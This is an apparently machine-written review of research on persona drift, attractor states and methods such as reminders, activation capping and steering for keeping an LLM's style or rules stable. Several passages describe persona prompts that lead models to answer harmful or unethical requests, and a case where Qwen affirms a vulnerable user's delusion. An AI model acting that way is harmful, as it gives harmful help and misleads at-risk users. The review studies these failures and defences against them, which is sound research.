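Text conversations can also settle into attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that conversations reach from different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. In some debates, a model argued against a copy of itself. The researchers turned each reply into a vector representing its meaning, then subtracted the average vector for that topic, so that the remaining differences reflected how a model argued more than what it argued about.

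The debates started in much the same region, but those from different models moved apart as they continued. Each model's debates tended to end in their own area, whatever the topic. This also happened when both copies were neutral participants with no assigned side. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the repeated debates ended in similar places.

However, their main score for the separation between these areas is not good evidence, and the repeated runs are more convincing. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and Ko and Geiping read any value above 1 as separation. But the distance between two sets of points already includes the spread within each, so the score is always above 1. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

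A judge model found differences in behaviour between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, with an average score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 was the most negative and the least likely to agree. A model's familiar style is therefore partly specific to that model. It also changes as developers release new models, so GPT-4's tendency to write rhymed quatrains is now mainly of historical interest.

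When two different models debated, their end points were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner:

pull = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here s_A and s_B are the points where the two models end when they debate themselves, and m is where model A ends when it debates model B. A pull of 0 means A did not move towards B, and 1 means it moved the full distance towards B. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. These values are probably too high. End points vary by chance, so after an unusual first debate, a model's second debate will tend to end nearer its own average, and the formula counts part of that change as movement towards the partner.

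According to the judge's scores, models commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated themselves. This suggests that a conversation partner with a strong style can move a model away from its usual habits. In the invented series, though, the user only sends short requests for another poem, so almost all the text that could influence the tone comes from the model.

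### Cycles and "spiritual bliss"

Repeated paraphrasing can settle into a cycle. Ko and Geiping describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models paraphrased a text, then kept paraphrasing the result, until the texts alternated between two versions. In an invented example, "The shop shut early" becomes "The store closed ahead of time", and the next paraphrase turns it back into "The shop shut early". Each paraphrase differs from the one before, so comparing neighbouring outputs would not reveal the repetition.

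Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the self-reinforcing nature of next-token prediction. In a later study that Ko and Geiping also describe, Tacheny (2026) found that the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether a loop narrowed or kept exploring. Asking for "another poem in this form" might therefore produce quite a different series from asking for "a poem unlike the previous ones".

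The best-known attractor is far from ordinary prose. In 2025, Anthropic reported on conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

The writer Scott Alexander has proposed that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, though nobody has established that this is the cause. If each reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be more than four times as effusive as the first. The conversations moved well beyond the way Claude normally writes, so they aren't examples of reversion. Over a long series, a small habit can grow into something stranger than the default, and this could in principle happen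 with an invented verse form too.

### Do human writers keep their style?

A human poet might not keep an invented style for long either. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared 412 human authors with three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and an early DeepSeek model). The authors had written scientific abstracts, blog posts or news articles over at least five years. For each human document, the models wrote one with the same topic keywords and target length.

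The researchers averaged each author's documents for every year and added up the changes from one year to the next. The humans' writing changed more in meaning than the matched model's in 75% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the model. It also changed more on a set of features covering emotion, personality and readability in 76% to 97% of comparisons, but it changed more in vocabulary in only 20% to 33%. The Olmo 3 stories similarly varied in wording while converging in meaning.

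In a second condition, the models also received summaries of their earlier outputs. This barely changed the results for meaning and emotional features, while the models' vocabulary tended to change even more. But summaries would carry over little of a style, and nobody had asked the models to develop or keep one. All three models are also old now.

The study shows that people's writing can change a great deal without anyone regarding it as a failure. It is less useful for understanding reversion, because adding up yearly changes ignores their direction. A writer who alternates between two moods can score higher than one who slowly abandons a style. A model that wrote every poem in its default style would score as just as steady as one that kept perfectly to its invented style.

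## Does the assistant's own character drift in long conversations?

In long conversations, an assigned persona (a character that a prompt asks the model to play) tends to fade towards the assistant persona, the model's default character. The assistant persona can also shift, so the default that an unusual style drifts back towards isn't completely fixed. The evidence that assigned personas fade is fairly strong, but the evidence about the default is more mixed, partly because the largest study of it measures how a model speaks, not its values.

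### How assigned characters fade

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. The models ranged in size from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system prompt described the role and told the model to stay in character. Each dialogue ran for just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs.

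In half of the dialogues, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other half, the user made requests typical of real chats, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and asked the same test questions after each fragment. This let them measure how the preceding dialogue affected a reply without generating a new dialogue for every question.

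A judge model scored the replies in the dialogues for knowledge of the character, style and staying in character. All three scores declined, and they declined faster when the user wanted help than in interviews. When the user wanted help, replies were significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered, while interview replies became significantly worse only in the final rounds. One researcher rated 50 replies by hand on a five-point scale, and 94% of those ratings were within a point of the judge's.

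Models playing characters reverted towards their default behaviour. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no character assigned. The researchers also searched for word patterns that distinguished replies in character from ordinary ones. For Gemini playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, "Magnificent" was typical of the character and "As an AI" of the default. After a full dialogue, they found 41% fewer of these patterns. These results are better evidence of reversion than the falling scores, since a model could also score badly by becoming incoherent.

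Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the description of the character. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of dialogue still differed at equal length. Copying might explain some of the difference, since each interview answer adds another example of Lestat's voice to the context, while a shortbread recipe leaves less room for that voice. But when the test questions were about the character's own life and expertise, the answers got worse by about the same amount after both kinds of dialogue, which we wouldn't expect if copying were the cause.

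Reversion also made the models safer in one respect. At the start, models playing characters complied with more harmful requests than they did by default, but this difference shrank as the dialogues went on. When playing Lestat, Gemma 3 27B at first described how to hurt someone, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. But models also refused more harmless requests after long interviews. Larger models kept their characters better, though even the largest lost some of them.

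### Does size help or hurt?

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models drifted more. The study tested nine models from the GPT, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families. Two copies of the same model discussed 36 personal themes, taken from a psychology experiment in which people had discussed them. Model size affected drift more than model family did, and assigning a persona did not reliably keep a model's identity steady.

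The two studies may not conflict. Choi and colleagues assigned no persona in their main comparison, so the models could only drift away from their defaults. Two of the ten main topics in the small open models' conversations were about being an AI, with words such as "users", "assist" and "digital". The largest open model's main topics included love for a mother and embarrassing memories, and none was about being an AI. Perhaps larger models are better at speaking as someone who would have such a conversation. That ability would help a model keep an assigned character, but it would also make the model more likely to slip into one that nobody asked for. This is speculative, because Llama 3.1 405B was the only model in the largest open group, and all nine models are now old.

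### Finding the assistant inside the model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers that make up a model's internal states.

They began with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers that didn't play the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the remaining answers to get a vector for the role, and did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

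a = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto a. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the default average was (6, 2), and the average of the roles was (2, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the axis runs along the first number, and the second doesn't affect a reply's position. A reply with activations (5, 7) would be at position 5, close to the assistant's average position of 6.

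Subtracting any two averages produces a direction, so this calculation alone doesn't show that the axis is important. A separate analysis, which left out the default assistant, found the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay close to the reviewers and consultants, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis (a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means identical). The roles therefore seem to differ inside the models mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

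The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more often took on a role completely. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

### Why therapy moves a model and coding doesn't

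To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of a model with a simulated user. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help. They moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or philosophised about whether AI is self-aware. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

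Users' requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the assistant end, while messages in which they confided distress or pressed the model to describe its own experience moved it away. Pushing base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves as therapists and consultants more often, so the therapist character is apparently not far from the assistant. The drift may depend on whether the user asks for limited help or for a personal bond and an inner life.

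A numerical summary of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. That may be right, but the analysis combined all four subjects, so some of the 53% to 77% could come from broad differences between subjects, such as therapy and coding.

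In one of their case studies, a prompt moved Qwen far from the assistant end by telling it to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information. Qwen consistently answered unethical requests in this role. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, it returned to its usual range and then refused about half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. If a few ordinary questions can bring a model back, some of the apparent drift in the therapy conversations may be a response to increasingly emotional messages rather than a change that builds up over the conversation.

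It's hard to tell from the axis whether a model is still following the invented verse form. Overall, writing conversations stayed near the assistant end, but requests for a particular authorial voice tended to move models away from it, and "poet" was among the roles least like the default in both Gemma and Qwen. A model could go back to its usual lines about silver light while staying far from the assistant end.

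### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the assistant end by force. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ on the axis. If h is the activation vector and a has been scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − a · min(⟨h, a⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, a⟩ is the current position. With τ = 3, an activation at position 5 stays as it is, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. One at position 1 moves up to 3. The rest of the vector doesn't change in either case. The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

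The researchers tested capping with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Since this is a relative reduction, a model that had given harmful replies 80% of the time would still give them about a third of the time. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the minimum.

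Capping also changed how models treated vulnerable users. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and said that relatives were worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously.

None of the capability tests measured creative writing. With capping, Qwen could still play the broker, although it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. But keeping activations near the assistant end could plausibly make an unusual voice harder to sustain.

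A model can be far from the assistant end without being harmful. In a test with Qwen, the further a role took the model from the assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, but the correlation was only moderate. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

### Personal questions after real coding sessions

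A day of programming with an assistant is very different from fifteen turns with a simulated user. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. The sessions contained between 28 and 2,484 user turns, and compaction occurred 169 times in total.

Asking the model a personal question during a session would change the session, so the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, asked the question in the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. They had 25 questions, and their main results use the five closest to coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?"

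Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how far each answer kept to the assistant register, the cautious and impersonal manner in which assistants often talk about themselves. An answer scored 3 if it fully kept that manner, for example by saying that the model has no personal preferences, and 0 if it stated a preference without any hedging. The researchers also asked each question after filler, meaningless text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real session. The drift gap is

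gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The comparison across models used one Claude Code session of 9,643 steps, counting each user or agent message as a step. The register fell by at least 0.30 on 17 of 23 models. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 12 points in the session.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
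| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 both have gaps near zero, but for different reasons. Llama mostly hedged after either text. Opus 4.1 already stated preferences freely after filler, so its score started low and had little room to fall. This may explain much of why Opus 4.1 is an exception, which Ding and colleagues describe as unexplained.

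Nearly all the models answered factual questions, such as "What is 7 times 8?", equally well after either text, so they hadn't simply become worse at answering questions. They also still identified themselves as AIs. In the six models for which the researchers compared types of question, the gap was 0.61 for the coding questions but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?"

A Claude model wrote the agent's side of this session. For models from other companies, the test therefore shows how much they adopt the manner of another model's transcript, rather than how much they drift over their own outputs. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested all 23 models on sessions the models wrote themselves.

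### An early shift that compaction doesn't undo

The shift often began almost immediately. Of four Claude models examined more closely, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the real session, and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5. Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift in the first 1,500 steps.

After this early start, the gap did not keep growing, and across all 57 sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, it was slightly smaller towards the end than near the beginning. This was partly due to the method, because the main measurements gave the model a fixed-size window of text, so the context didn't get longer later in the session. But when the researchers used complete sessions, the gap still hardly changed from start to end (+0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.18).

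Compaction made little difference either. Over the 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a summary may still affect the register. In the session used to compare models, the researchers measured 100 steps after each compaction. Some models shift within 25 steps of a fresh start, so compaction could have reset them and later work could have shifted them again before the measurement.

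The details of a session didn't seem to affect the assistant's register much. Text from an unrelated session shifted it about as far as the real session did, and so did the real session in shuffled order. The drift therefore appears to come from working text in general rather than from a particular history between the user and the model. That history does matter when a model copies a specific mistake.

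Even meaningless text may have some effect. In one check, real sessions scored 0.20 lower than filler but 0.68 lower than an empty context. If the two comparisons are otherwise alike, filler alone lowered the score by almost half a point, and the content of real sessions accounts for less than a third of the 0.68 gap. This is hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' statement that content-free text does not produce a comparable shift.

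### How much depends on the judge

GPT-5 also scored 190 of the answers as a check on the judge. The two judges gave the same score 61% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate (κ = 0.42). The average gap was 0.32 with either judge, so their disagreements about individual answers didn't change the overall result.

Differences between judges matter more when the gap is small. The main judge found an average gap of 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions. Five judges from different model families gave averages from −0.12 to +0.17, with a combined estimate of 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 3, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 shifted at all by this measure. The judges agreed more on the order of the models, and all of them found larger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

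Newer models are not consistently steadier. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model they tested. Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 Astra's was practically zero.

The shift also appeared in a test that needed no judge. The researchers told models to reply with one command for a computer's command line and nothing else. Four older Claude models followed this instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler, and in most cases their replies were several times longer. When the instruction specified the exact output, such as a particular string of code, a real session had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A change of manner can evidently lead a model to break a format rule if the rule leaves room for extra words. In the invented verse form, a chattier model might introduce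 each poem with a sentence without necessarily changing the line count.

### One short exchange

Ding and colleagues could reverse the shift with an exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then shows it an example of a bare command as a reply. They inserted the anchor once, after the session and before the question. To find out which part of it mattered, they also tried placebo exchanges of the same shape that didn't mention the model's character. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions:

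| Inserted before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between 26% and 45% of the anchor's improvement, so part of the anchor's effect is a general reset that any short, orderly exchange can cause. In a separate test of strict output formats, this reset seemed to account for the whole effect. Sonnet 5 followed the formats 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 90% with the anchor and 89% with a placebo.

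The rest of the improvement on personal questions may only show that the model followed a recent instruction, not that it returned to its own character. The anchor says that the model has no preferences, and the next message asks for one. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.1, which hadn't drifted. The anchor still raised its score from 0.93 to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler, and made its manner more cautious than its default.

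With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score was still at its maximum after 20 further exchanges about coding. The anchor worked slightly better when placed in the conversation than in the system prompt, perhaps because recent messages have more influence.

### A favourite language is not a change of values

A model that names a favourite programming language after a long session has changed its register, but it hasn't necessarily acquired a preference or changed its values. In one pair of answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended Python both times. After filler, it said that it had no personal favourites, then called Python "often excellent". After the real session, it dropped the disclaimer, answered "Python" and gave its reasons.

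The scoring also treats hedging as the assistant's proper manner. Opus 4.1's answers after filler suggest that training doesn't always produce this manner, so a low score can reflect how a model ordinarily talks. Ding and colleagues say they measure register, not a hidden persona, and warn against using the scores to rank models by safety.

Evidence of changed values would have to come from choices with consequences, such as whether a model still refuses a dangerous request or honestly reports a failed test after hours of work. The studies by Luz de Araujo and Lu found changes in what models refused, but those changes came with assigned characters or attempts to manipulate the model, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary coding has a similar effect.

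Register also seems to be distinct from position on the Assistant Axis. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end, its position recovered but its register score fell slightly. A stronger intervention might have restored the register too, since they added the push at a single layer and Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. Still, the distinction could explain why coding kept models near the assistant end in Lu and colleagues' conversations but changed their answers in Ding and colleagues' test. Lu and colleagues measured the models while they were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues told them to set the code aside and talk about themselves.

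## What keeps a rule or a style in place?

Restating the rules in every request is the best-supported remedy that any user can apply. It slows drift in most tests but doesn't stop it, and it probably does little for a rule that a model can recall but has difficulty applying, such as an exact word count. Reasoning before writing helps more with such rules, while steering or further training can reduce the model's tendency to return to its default style. Almost all the evidence comes from personas, formatting rules and word games, so conclusions about an invented verse form are partly inference.

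### When to remind a model, and what to say

Split-softmax and Structured State Anchoring both give a rule more weight, but neither study compared reminders given at different times. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) did, using four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models that had not seen the student's description rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54.

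The software removed each reminder from the context after one reply. Some conversations had three reminders on a fixed schedule. In others, the software sent one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value. The reminder either repeated the full description of the student or just told the model to remember its persona. In a final condition, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences about what to correct.

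| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Generic | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Generic | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after drift was detected had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It didn't use fewer reminders either, because drift typically triggered four or five of the generic or full ones. A fixed schedule is simpler and needs no judges to detect drift.

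The 87% overstates how much the specific correction helped, because it leaves out the several points that scores had already dropped before the first reminder. Over the whole conversation, the correction reduced the average fall from about 20 points to about 8, or by roughly 60%. The model that wrote the corrections was also given ratings for the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so a different measure of the student's character might show a smaller gain. Still, telling a model which behaviour has slipped is probably more useful than telling it to stay in character.

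The effect of a reminder seems to wear off quickly. With the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points on average between ratings without a reminder and hardly changed with one. The 5-point figure includes the early decline, so it exaggerates the contrast. Sending five reminders instead of three made little difference, but Leins and colleagues did not test a reminder before every reply.

### A list of the rules in force

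A reminder has to contain the right rules, which is harder when the user keeps changing them. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or staying under 80 words. Programs checked every reply. Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Some of this decline may be due to the number of rules, since conversations started with one or two and could later have three at once.

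Asking the model to list the current rules before each reply lowered its average compliance from 79% to 59% and the share of error-free conversations from 27.5% to 8.8%. Only 0.3% of the lists were correct. They left out rules, mixed up different kinds of rules, included details of the task as rules, and never recorded that a rule had been withdrawn. Each faulty list was then in the context immediately before the reply it was supposed to guide.

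A list compiled by a program, which Varshney and Yadav call a ledger, worked better because the researchers had scripted every change, so the program could work out exactly which rules applied at each turn without interpreting the conversation. On a test set with some additional kinds of rule, adding this list to the request raised compliance from 80% to 88% and the share of flawless conversations from 29% to 39%. These results are a best case, because in an ordinary chat someone or something first has to recognise that "forget the bullets" withdraws a rule.

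The list also has to leave out the withdrawn rules. When the program included them under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the model followed them 38% of the time, compared with 13% when it had no list.

*StateWise* also trained the model to keep its own list. After learning from its own successful replies, the model wrote an exactly correct list in 92% of cases with familiar kinds of rule. But on the wider test set it now followed withdrawn rules about 25% of the time, nearly twice as often as before, so keeping track of the rules and obeying them were evidently separate skills. A short further stage used 931 pairs of replies to train the model to prefer replies that dropped a withdrawn rule over replies that kept it. This reduced the rate of following withdrawn rules to 9% and raised the share of flawless conversations to 37%.

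The training reduced the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, from 72.5% to 66.0%. An equal blend of the trained and original weights reversed most of this drop but also removed the improvement on withdrawn rules.

Larger models probably won't write lists as poor as those in *StateWise*, which tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The larger models in Zhu and Yuan's tests could usually restate their one rule, and they rarely followed an outdated rule that appeared only in the conversation. Varshney and Yadav also acknowledge that stronger models may have little of this problem. But larger models do seem to need an accurate list, because those in Zhu and Yuan's tests usually followed the outdated rule when a reminder still contained it.

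Training is less certain to help with invented rules, whatever the model's size. When the test included six kinds of rule the model had not trained on, it got only about half of its lists exactly right. An invented verse form could easily consist entirely of such rules.

### Reasoning and blocked words

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps a model apply rules it has just read. Two small models played Taboo in Italian, where they had to describe a target word in up to 30 words without using any of five forbidden words or related forms. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, followed the rules in 72.2% of its descriptions without reasoning and 97.4% with it. Its few failures with reasoning involved only related forms.

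Thinking also protected models from their own earlier mistakes in the running-total experiment. Each Taboo description was a single output, not part of a series, so that result shows instead that reasoning can lower the ordinary error rate. Reasoning takes extra time and tokens, though, and it did not consistently make the descriptions easier for a judge model to guess.

Software can also enforce a ban by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. This raised the success rate of the other model, Gemma 3 4B, from 91.2% to 98.5%. But gpt-oss-20b with reasoning scored 92.3% with blocking, slightly worse than with instructions alone. Nearly all the failures under blocking came from using the target word itself, which the software had not blocked. In the verse form, blocking could reliably keep out "we" and "our", but the poems could still become warmer through other words.

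### Keeping bad examples out of the context

Blocking and reminders don't remove the earlier outputs that a model may be copying. In the running-total task, shortening the context helped, and so did correcting the mistakes in it. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a client and an adviser, in which one model can gradually start to talk like the other. Before each reply, their software kept the wording of every earlier message but labelled it "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to speak.

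In a test with 50 personas and three models, the labels reduced drift and, according to human checkers, eliminated the echoing. The measure of drift is weak because it compares a client's answers about concerns, emotions and motivations during the conversation with those given beforehand, so a client who felt better after good advice would count as having drifted.

Knowing who wrote each message can't stop a model from copying its own poems, because it wrote all of them. Marking them "approved" or "rejected" might help a little, but leaving the rejected ones out of the prompt is safer. In the *Contextual Drag* experiments, models still did worse on most tasks when the prompt told them a draft was wrong.

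### Steering at every token

A method called DIAL changes a model's internal states as it writes, so the instruction doesn't have to compete with a growing conversation. *DIAL* (2026) builds on the technique of running a model with and without an instruction and exaggerating the difference. For each possible next token y, the target probability is

π_α(y) ∝ π_without(y)^(1−α) · π_with(y)^α

Here α sets the strength of the instruction's effect. Setting α = 1 gives the same result as ordinary prompting, and α = 2 exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model is choosing between a flat and a warm phrase, and gives the flat one a probability of 10% without the instruction and 30% with it. At α = 2, the flat phrase's probability is 62%.

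Running the model twice for every token is slow, so *DIAL* trains a small add-on to produce nearly the same effect in one run. The add-on uses the instruction and the last 16 internal states it has edited to compute a direction and a minimum position along it. If the current state is below that minimum, the add-on moves it up. Activation capping also sets a minimum, but along one fixed direction, while the add-on's direction can change with every token.

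In a ten-turn test, Gemma 2 9B had to work a given concept, such as superhero characters, into its answers to ordinary questions. Two judge models scored from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept came through.

| How the model received the concept | Score at turn 10 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.16 |
| Instruction in the first message only | 0.20 |
| Steering at every token, no written instruction | 0.69 |
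| Instruction in every message | 1.27 |
| Instruction in every message, plus steering | 1.62 |

Restating the instruction did much better than steering alone, and combining the two did best. When the instruction was given only once, it lost most of its effect by the second turn, when its score fell from 1.44 to 0.64. That drop is too sudden for gradual dilution, so the model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first question. If so, the comparison makes steering look better than it should.

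Steering also weakened from its score of 1.55 at the first turn, partly because the add-on had been trained only on single replies. A version trained with unrelated earlier turns in the context held up much better. Its overall score, which also covers relevance and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over the ten turns, while the ordinary version's was 0.75 at turn 10.

The method hardly slows the model down, but strong steering can make the writing less coherent. In a separate persona test with the same model, coherence averaged 84 out of 100 with ordinary prompting and 74 with steering at α = 2. Steering is also poor at enforcing precise rules. On IFEval, steering alone satisfied every instruction in 53.8% of prompts, against 72.8% for ordinary prompting. The Taboo study used a different kind of steering, which pushed Gemma 3 4B away from the forbidden concepts. The model then kept within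 the rules only 55.7% of the time, up from 34.0% when it had no help and didn't know which words were forbidden.

Steering would therefore help more with the verse form's flat tone than with its line count. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which users of a closed chat service don't have.

### Training a character into the weights

If training made the flat tone part of a model's default style, the model would revert to that tone. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues tested this approach in *Open Character Training* (2025) with assistant characters, one of them poetic. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions in that character, and preference training taught a smaller model to favour those answers over its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character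 and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those as well.

In one experiment, models playing 11 different characters were told, for example, to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A classifier then identified which character it judged had written each reply. On average across the three models tested, it recognised trained characters more reliably than those created by a system prompt or steering. The prompted characters often went back to sounding like a generic assistant.

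The second test is closer to reversion. The original model answered a question in its ordinary style, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. Without the second stage of training, they were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, because the models more often copied the ordinary style of the first reply. Training can therefore help a model keep its character after one reply in the wrong style, but the test didn't measure whether it still helps after thirteen such replies.

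The trained models' replies also won most comparisons for coherence against replies from prompted and steered models. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the answers the trained models learned to imitate, so it may have favoured its own style.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't reduce general capabilities, except when it gives the model a deliberately harmful character, but their results are mixed. The two benevolent characters lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, from 54.7% to about 47.5%, but raised its score on another test by more than ten points. None of the tests covered creative writing, and all three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

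Some evidence suggests that training also helps over longer conversations. Leins and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded models for staying consistent with a persona over many turns, reducing inconsistency by more than 55%. But a separate training run would be a lot of work for a series of twenty poems, and each change of form would require another.

### A procedure for the verse form

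No study seems to have tested a complete procedure for keeping an invented style, but a program or a patient user could follow one built from the existing findings.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turn the tone into yes-or-no rules | Inferred |
| Make a new request for each poem, with the current rules | Restating tested on concepts, personas and formatting rules; new requests inferred |
| Show two approved poems | Inferred |
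| Leave out failed poems | Tested on arithmetic and mathematics |
| Check each rule separately and name the one that failed | Program checks tested on formatting rules; specific corrections tested on personas |
| Revise, with a limit on attempts | Tested on invented languages and formatting rules |

The four written rules need little work beyond deciding whether "rust" counts as a colour. The flat tone needs its own rules. Each line could be one complete sentence of at most ten words, describing something a passer-by could see. The rules could also ban comparisons, words for feelings, and words the default style often uses, such as "light" and "whispers". A program can count words and find banned ones, but a judge model would have to decide whether a line contains a comparison.

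Trying the new rules on the approved first poem can show whether they reject too much. A rule against objects that behave like people would catch light that whispers, but a strict judge might also reject the buses that "wait" outside the clinic.

Telling Gemma 3 4B to avoid the Taboo words, which it would often have used otherwise, raised its success rate from 34.0% to 91.2%. In *StateWise*, naming withdrawn rules brought them back, but those rules described things the model would rarely have done unprompted. The request should therefore name the default style's habits and leave out any rule that no longer applies.

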